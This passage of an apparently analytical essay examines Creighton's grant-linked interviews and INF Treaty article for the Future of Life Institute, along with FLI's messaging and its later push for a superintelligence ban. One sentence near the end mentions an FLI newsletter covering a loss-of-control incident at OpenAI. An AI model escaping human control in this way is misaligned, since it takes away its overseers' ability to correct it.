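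The Platzer interview is the most troubling case. Platzer works on systems that combine software with physical movement, such as self-driving cars, and his group built KeYmaera X, a program for proving that their controllers are safe. Creighton gives a good explanation of one advance, which cut the code that has to be right for a proof to be trustworthy from about 66,000 lines to 2,000. She then quotes Platzer calling the tool a "gigantic, quantum leap" and claiming that it is far more rigorous than anyone else's work, but she quotes no outside expert. She also doesn't tell readers that FLI's grant had supported "major contributions" to KeYmaera X, according to Revathi Kumar's *AI Researcher Andre Platzer* (2016).

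In principle, a funder can reasonably publish articles about the work it pays for. It knows the researchers, and few newspapers would have published two articles on self-reference in theorem provers. Creighton could also be careful with a technical claim. She explains that Dietterich's method for detecting unfamiliar objects can guarantee catching, for example, 99% of them, but only if the system has a representative sample and doesn't underestimate how many unfamiliar objects the sample contains.

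But a funder also benefits when its choices look good. Creighton's interview with Selman came out two days after the Future of Life Institute (2018) announced its second round of funding, from the same $10 million Elon Musk had pledged. FLI therefore had an interest in showing that the first round had produced something. This conflict of interest matters most where an article needs a critic. An independent reporter might have asked another logician whether Kumar's project had succeeded, or asked a rival of Platzer's about the quantum leap. Creighton did neither, though it isn't known whether FLI discouraged it or the format didn't call for it.

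FLI didn't hide the grants, since its website lists the recipients and sums, but a reader of a single article shouldn't have to search for them. The missing notes may be an oversight, or may have disappeared when FLI rebuilt the site. Open Philanthropy handled a similar conflict better when it wrote about the $1,186,000 it gave FLI for the 2015 round. Its page opens by disclosing that FLI's staff reviewed the text before publication. Some FLI podcasts, such as *Creative AI with Mark Riedl*, had a standard disclaimer that interviews don't necessarily represent FLI's views. That wouldn't have been enough for Kumar or Platzer, because readers needed to know who had paid for the research.

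## How the articles fitted FLI's strategy and how they were received

Only one of Creighton's known articles for FLI has no connection with its grants. FLI published *The Breakdown of the INF* under her name on 5 February 2019, four days after the United States announced it was suspending the INF Treaty. The treaty banned all nuclear and conventional ground-launched missiles with a range of 500 to 5,500 km, and led to the elimination of 2,692 weapons. Creighton writes that the treaty built the trust behind later agreements and helped to end the Cold War. Most of her article is about who was to blame for its collapse.

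The United States complained about one Russian missile, the 9M729, which it said could fly further than 500 km, but it had not published its evidence. None of the American experts Creighton interviewed disputed that Russia was breaking the treaty, but many thought their own government had done too little to save it. Martin Hellman, an emeritus professor at Stanford who analyses nuclear risk, told FLI that countries should negotiate first over any alleged violation and withdraw only if that fails. He expected the sudden American withdrawal to add to other countries' doubts about American promises, for example in talks on North Korea's nuclear weapons. In January, Russia had offered to display its missile if the United States displayed its launchers in Romania, which Russia considered a violation too. The United States refused because it thought an inspection under Russian control would not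 let its experts check the missile properly.

Creighton then discusses China, which had never joined the treaty. Mark Fitzpatrick of the International Institute for Strategic Studies thought China was the "real reason" for the American decision. According to estimates in a report for Congress, China had about 2,000 missiles, 95% of which the treaty would have banned. Creighton adds that China had only about 280 nuclear warheads, while Russia and the United States had more than 6,000 each. Pranay Vaddi of the Carnegie Endowment agreed that China was a serious military challenge, but warned that new American missiles in Asia would cause political problems there and could start a missile race.

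This is better reporting than her articles on grant holders, because the people in it disagree and she gives facts that weaken each side's case. It still leans against the suspension, since politicians defend it but no independent expert does, and she calls the situation "dire". Her timetable is also muddled. She distinguishes suspension from withdrawal and presents the treaty's last six months as part of a suspension, but a few lines later she calls them the "formal withdrawal period". The treaty did end on 2 August 2019, the date she gave.

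Creighton doesn't mention AI in the text. Its two suggestions for further reading are a timeline of accidental near-wars and a map of American nuclear targets from 1956. AI appears only around the article, in links to FLI posts about regulating it and in a footer that calls FLI the "world's oldest and largest AI think tank", though MIRI is much older. The posts date from 2024 and 2025, so readers in 2019 didn't see those links. FLI's readers were already familiar with the treaty. The Future of Life Institute's *Trump Pulls US Out of Nuclear Treaty* (2018) had appeared the previous October, when Trump first said he would leave it.

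### AI beside other dangers

FLI's newsletters put AI next to nuclear weapons, biology and climate change, usually without explaining what they had in common. Kumar's *FLI February, 2019 Newsletter* (2019) opens with a long interview with Matthew Meselson, a biologist who helped bring about the international ban on biological weapons. Two podcast episodes on AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend, come next, followed by the opening lines of Creighton's missile article. Kumar's October issue listed ten episodes of a podcast on the climate crisis and included an interview with the computer scientist Stuart Russell about keeping control of AI. The December issue added an article on gene drives, which spread a genetic change through a wild population and might eradicate malaria.

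A sign-up form that FLI sent out in early 2019 let readers choose between AI, climate change, nuclear weapons and biotechnology, so FLI evidently knew that some of them cared about only one of these subjects.

Tegmark and two co-authors, one of them from a doctors' campaign against nuclear war, wrote an editorial in the BMJ, a medical journal. They argued that doctors had helped to win earlier weapons bans and should now oppose autonomous weapons, which can select and kill people without a human decision. The Future of Life Institute promoted the editorial in March 2019.

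FLI's staff gave broader reasons in their December 2019 podcast. Tegmark's "wisdom race" applies to any powerful technology. Tucker Davey feared that if people could not cooperate on advanced technology, "we'll inevitably find some way to destroy ourselves", whether through AI, nuclear weapons or synthetic biology. Lucas Perry said that preventing an arms race in autonomous weapons was a crucial first step. He thought that if countries failed at that, they would probably find it much harder to agree on more advanced AI.

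FLI could also point to success stories in the history of weapons, while AI did not yet have any. It gave its annual $50,000 award first to Vasili Arkhipov and then to Stanislav Petrov, Soviet officers who each helped avert a nuclear war, and in 2019 to Meselson. Tegmark wanted the award to encourage people who might have to prevent the next catastrophe, even if that meant disobeying orders.

The comparison is persuasive because people who doubt that software could threaten humanity already know that nuclear weapons can. It is less useful as a guide to policy. Governments own the missiles, inspectors can count them, and nobody needs one for ordinary work. Companies build AI, and the same system can be both useful and dangerous. The dispute over the 9M729 missile is discouraging because two governments with decades of experience in arms control could not settle whether it broke a rule about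 range. *Governing AI* would have been stronger with an example like this, but Creighton never connected her two subjects.

### How the staff thought about messaging

In the same podcast, Kirsten Gronlund described her job as working out "what is most important to communicate about what FLI does", then experimenting with different forms and messages to communicate it. She also wanted to bring more people into a field she called very male and very white. The Women for the Future campaign, which she named as one of her favourite projects of 2019, profiled 34 women, including a state senator and a professional poker player.

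Davey had been working for a few months on how FLI should talk about advanced AI. He said that five years of money and hype had given people new ideas, and that the message had to adapt to "a quickly changing public understanding of AI" and differ between policymakers, investors and the general public. He also hoped the work would help people concerned about AI risk to understand their own core beliefs, which suggests that FLI had no settled message about AGI at the end of 2019. Creighton's last known article had come out nine months earlier, so her known articles were not a product of Davey's strategy.

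Ian Rusconi, who edited the podcasts, praised them for a "tightrope act" between specialists and a popular audience. He said they explained jargon without talking down to newcomers and had enough substance for experts. He was talking about audio, but it is fair to judge Creighton's interviews with Ramana Kumar by the same standard, and they serve a general reader better than a specialist.

Tegmark told AI policy researchers not to despair if politicians ignored them, because "eventually some bad stuff is going to happen" and leaders would then need a plan. He said experts should agree on one in advance. On this view, an article like *Governing AI* could be worth publishing even if few people read it at the time, as long as it drew researchers into the field. He also complained of "ethics washing", in which companies set up ethics committees to avoid rules. He thought the people who talked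 loudest about ethics were often the most dismissive of the risks from human-level AI.

### Evidence of an audience

No readership figures for Creighton's FLI articles are public, and no reviews, reprints or forum discussions of them are known. The available evidence mostly concerns FLI's other work.

Perry said that FLI's podcasts together had more than 200,000 listens in 2019. He listed the main podcast's most popular episodes so far as an interview with Tegmark about his book *Life 3.0*, a staff conversation about hope for 2019, and *The Climate Crisis as an Existential Threat*, in that order. Two weeks later, Kumar named two different episodes as the most popular of 2019, one on the side effects of climate change and one on applying AI safety and ethics today. Perry called the climate episode in his list "more recent", which suggests that it also came out in 2019. If it did, the two lists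 are hard to reconcile, though they may use different measures. Both lists include an episode on climate change, so the audience did not come only for AI.

There is nothing comparable for written articles. Jared Brown, who advised FLI on government affairs, said it was "sometimes very difficult to see the end benefit" of the podcasts, website and newsletter. He knew only from anecdotes that leading policymakers and researchers used them. Gronlund admitted that the website was not very user-friendly and that the way it was organised made good material hard to find. This probably affected Creighton's articles as much as anything else on the site, especially once they were no longer in the latest newsletter.

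FLI made some effort to promote Creighton's work, producing a short video summary of the missile article. The page for *Governing AI* links to a Russian translation, but doesn't name the translator or show how many people read it. FLI's newsletters for February and March 2019 introduced the missile article and the two Kumar interviews without naming her, although the August 2018 issue had named her.

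At the end of 2019, FLI listed eight highlights of the year: a conference, a video, an award, three podcast series, the Women for the Future campaign and a fiction contest. The list included none of the year's reported articles, by Creighton or anyone else. Their absence reflects FLI's priorities more than the quality of Creighton's articles.

The only known citation is in *Recursive self-improvement*, an entry in KidzSearch's online encyclopedia for children, which lists Creighton's first interview with Ramana Kumar as its first reference. The entry also cites an article from March 2025, so it still cited her interview about six years after the interview appeared. But children's encyclopedias often adapt text from larger ones, and KidzSearch may have copied the reference along with the text.

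### The objection about present harms

Objections to warnings about AI are older than Creighton's articles. *AI Risk Skepticism* (2021), a survey of such objections, cites Alexander Kruel's 2011 essay *Why I am skeptical of risks from AI*. FLI's most persistent critics accept that AI is dangerous but object to its choice of which dangers to emphasise.

Margaret Mitchell, a researcher in AI ethics, made this criticism in 2023, after FLI published an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model. The letter cited a paper she had co-written. Mitchell said the letter treated questionable ideas as given and promoted priorities that benefited FLI's supporters. She said ignoring the harm AI was already doing was "a privilege that some of us don't have". Tegmark replied that people should take both short-term and long-term risks seriously.

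FLI's record in 2019 partly supports his reply. That autumn it objected to an American housing proposal that would have protected lenders and landlords from discrimination claims if they used an approved algorithm. Brown illustrated the danger with a bank officer who thinks an applicant deserves a loan that the algorithm has refused. The officer would follow the algorithm, because only overruling it would expose them to a lawsuit. In the same month another staff member, Richard Mallah, gave a talk on how AI safety and AI ethics overlap more as AI becomes more capable.

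Still, a comment on a housing rule reaches far fewer people than an open letter signed by Elon Musk. Mitchell's point was about priorities, and an organisation can work on present harms while its best-known statements draw attention away from them. How much this matters depends on whether the two kinds of risk need different remedies. Testing systems before release and holding companies liable would help with both, but a pause on larger models would do little for someone denied a loan by an existing algorithm.

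### FLI's message in 2025 and 2026

In October 2025, FLI published a *Statement on Superintelligence* that called for a ban on developing AI far more capable than people. The ban would last until there was "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably" and strong public support. The signatories included the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, Prince Harry, and former Trump adviser Steve Bannon. FLI now says it opposes developing AI that poses large-scale risks to humanity.

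In March 2026, FLI followed the statement with a *Pro-Human AI Declaration*, which repeated the call for a prohibition. The declaration also called for compulsory safety tests before companies release AI products to consumers, and criminal liability for executives responsible for catastrophic harm. More than a million people had signed it by September. That month, FLI also addressed present harms, with a new online hub about AI lawsuits and news of a settlement with Meta on child safety. Florida's governor had already told state agencies to work with FLI on protecting families from dangerous AI companions. This work is closer to what Mitchell wanted than the 2023 letter was, though the prohibition remains the most prominent request.

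FLI asked for much less in 2018. On the day *Governing AI* appeared, California's legislature endorsed FLI's Asilomar AI Principles, a list of 23 aims for safe and beneficial AI. Kumar led the newsletter with the news. The endorsement placed no obligations on AI companies, and Creighton asked only for investment in research. A year later, Anthony Aguirre was still asking what "soft or hard regulations might we contemplate".

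FLI was already campaigning for a ban on autonomous weapons, however, and had supported the treaty banning nuclear weapons. The missile agreement that Creighton defended had also outlawed an entire class of weapons, so in that respect her article about it is closer to FLI's present position than *Governing AI* is. The new step was to demand a ban on a general technology that does not yet exist and that companies are spending heavily to build. Tegmark had said in 2019 that trying to stop technology was hopeless. He could fairly answer that FLI wants to stop only one kind of AI, but the emphasis has clearly moved from managing the technology to forbidding part of it.

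The tone has also changed. The December 2019 newsletter led with a conversation between Tegmark and the historian Yuval Noah Harari about consciousness and myth. Recent issues have titles such as *"Dangerously close"* and *What do Bernie and Bannon agree on?* The August 2026 issue, *The most urgent warning shot yet*, covered a loss-of-control incident at OpenAI. Tegmark had expected this kind of event to make leaders listen, and FLI now had specific demands ready.

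FLI's sign-up form lists more than 70,000 newsletter readers, while a second form on the same pages lists over 20,000. The second figure is undated, so it can't be taken as the readership in Creighton's time, and the growth since 2019 is unknown.

Nothing connects the change in FLI's message to Creighton's articles. More obvious explanations are that AI has become far more capable since 2019 and that FLI has far more money to campaign with. It received about $665 million in cryptocurrency in 2021, almost a hundred times what it gave out in the grant round she wrote about.
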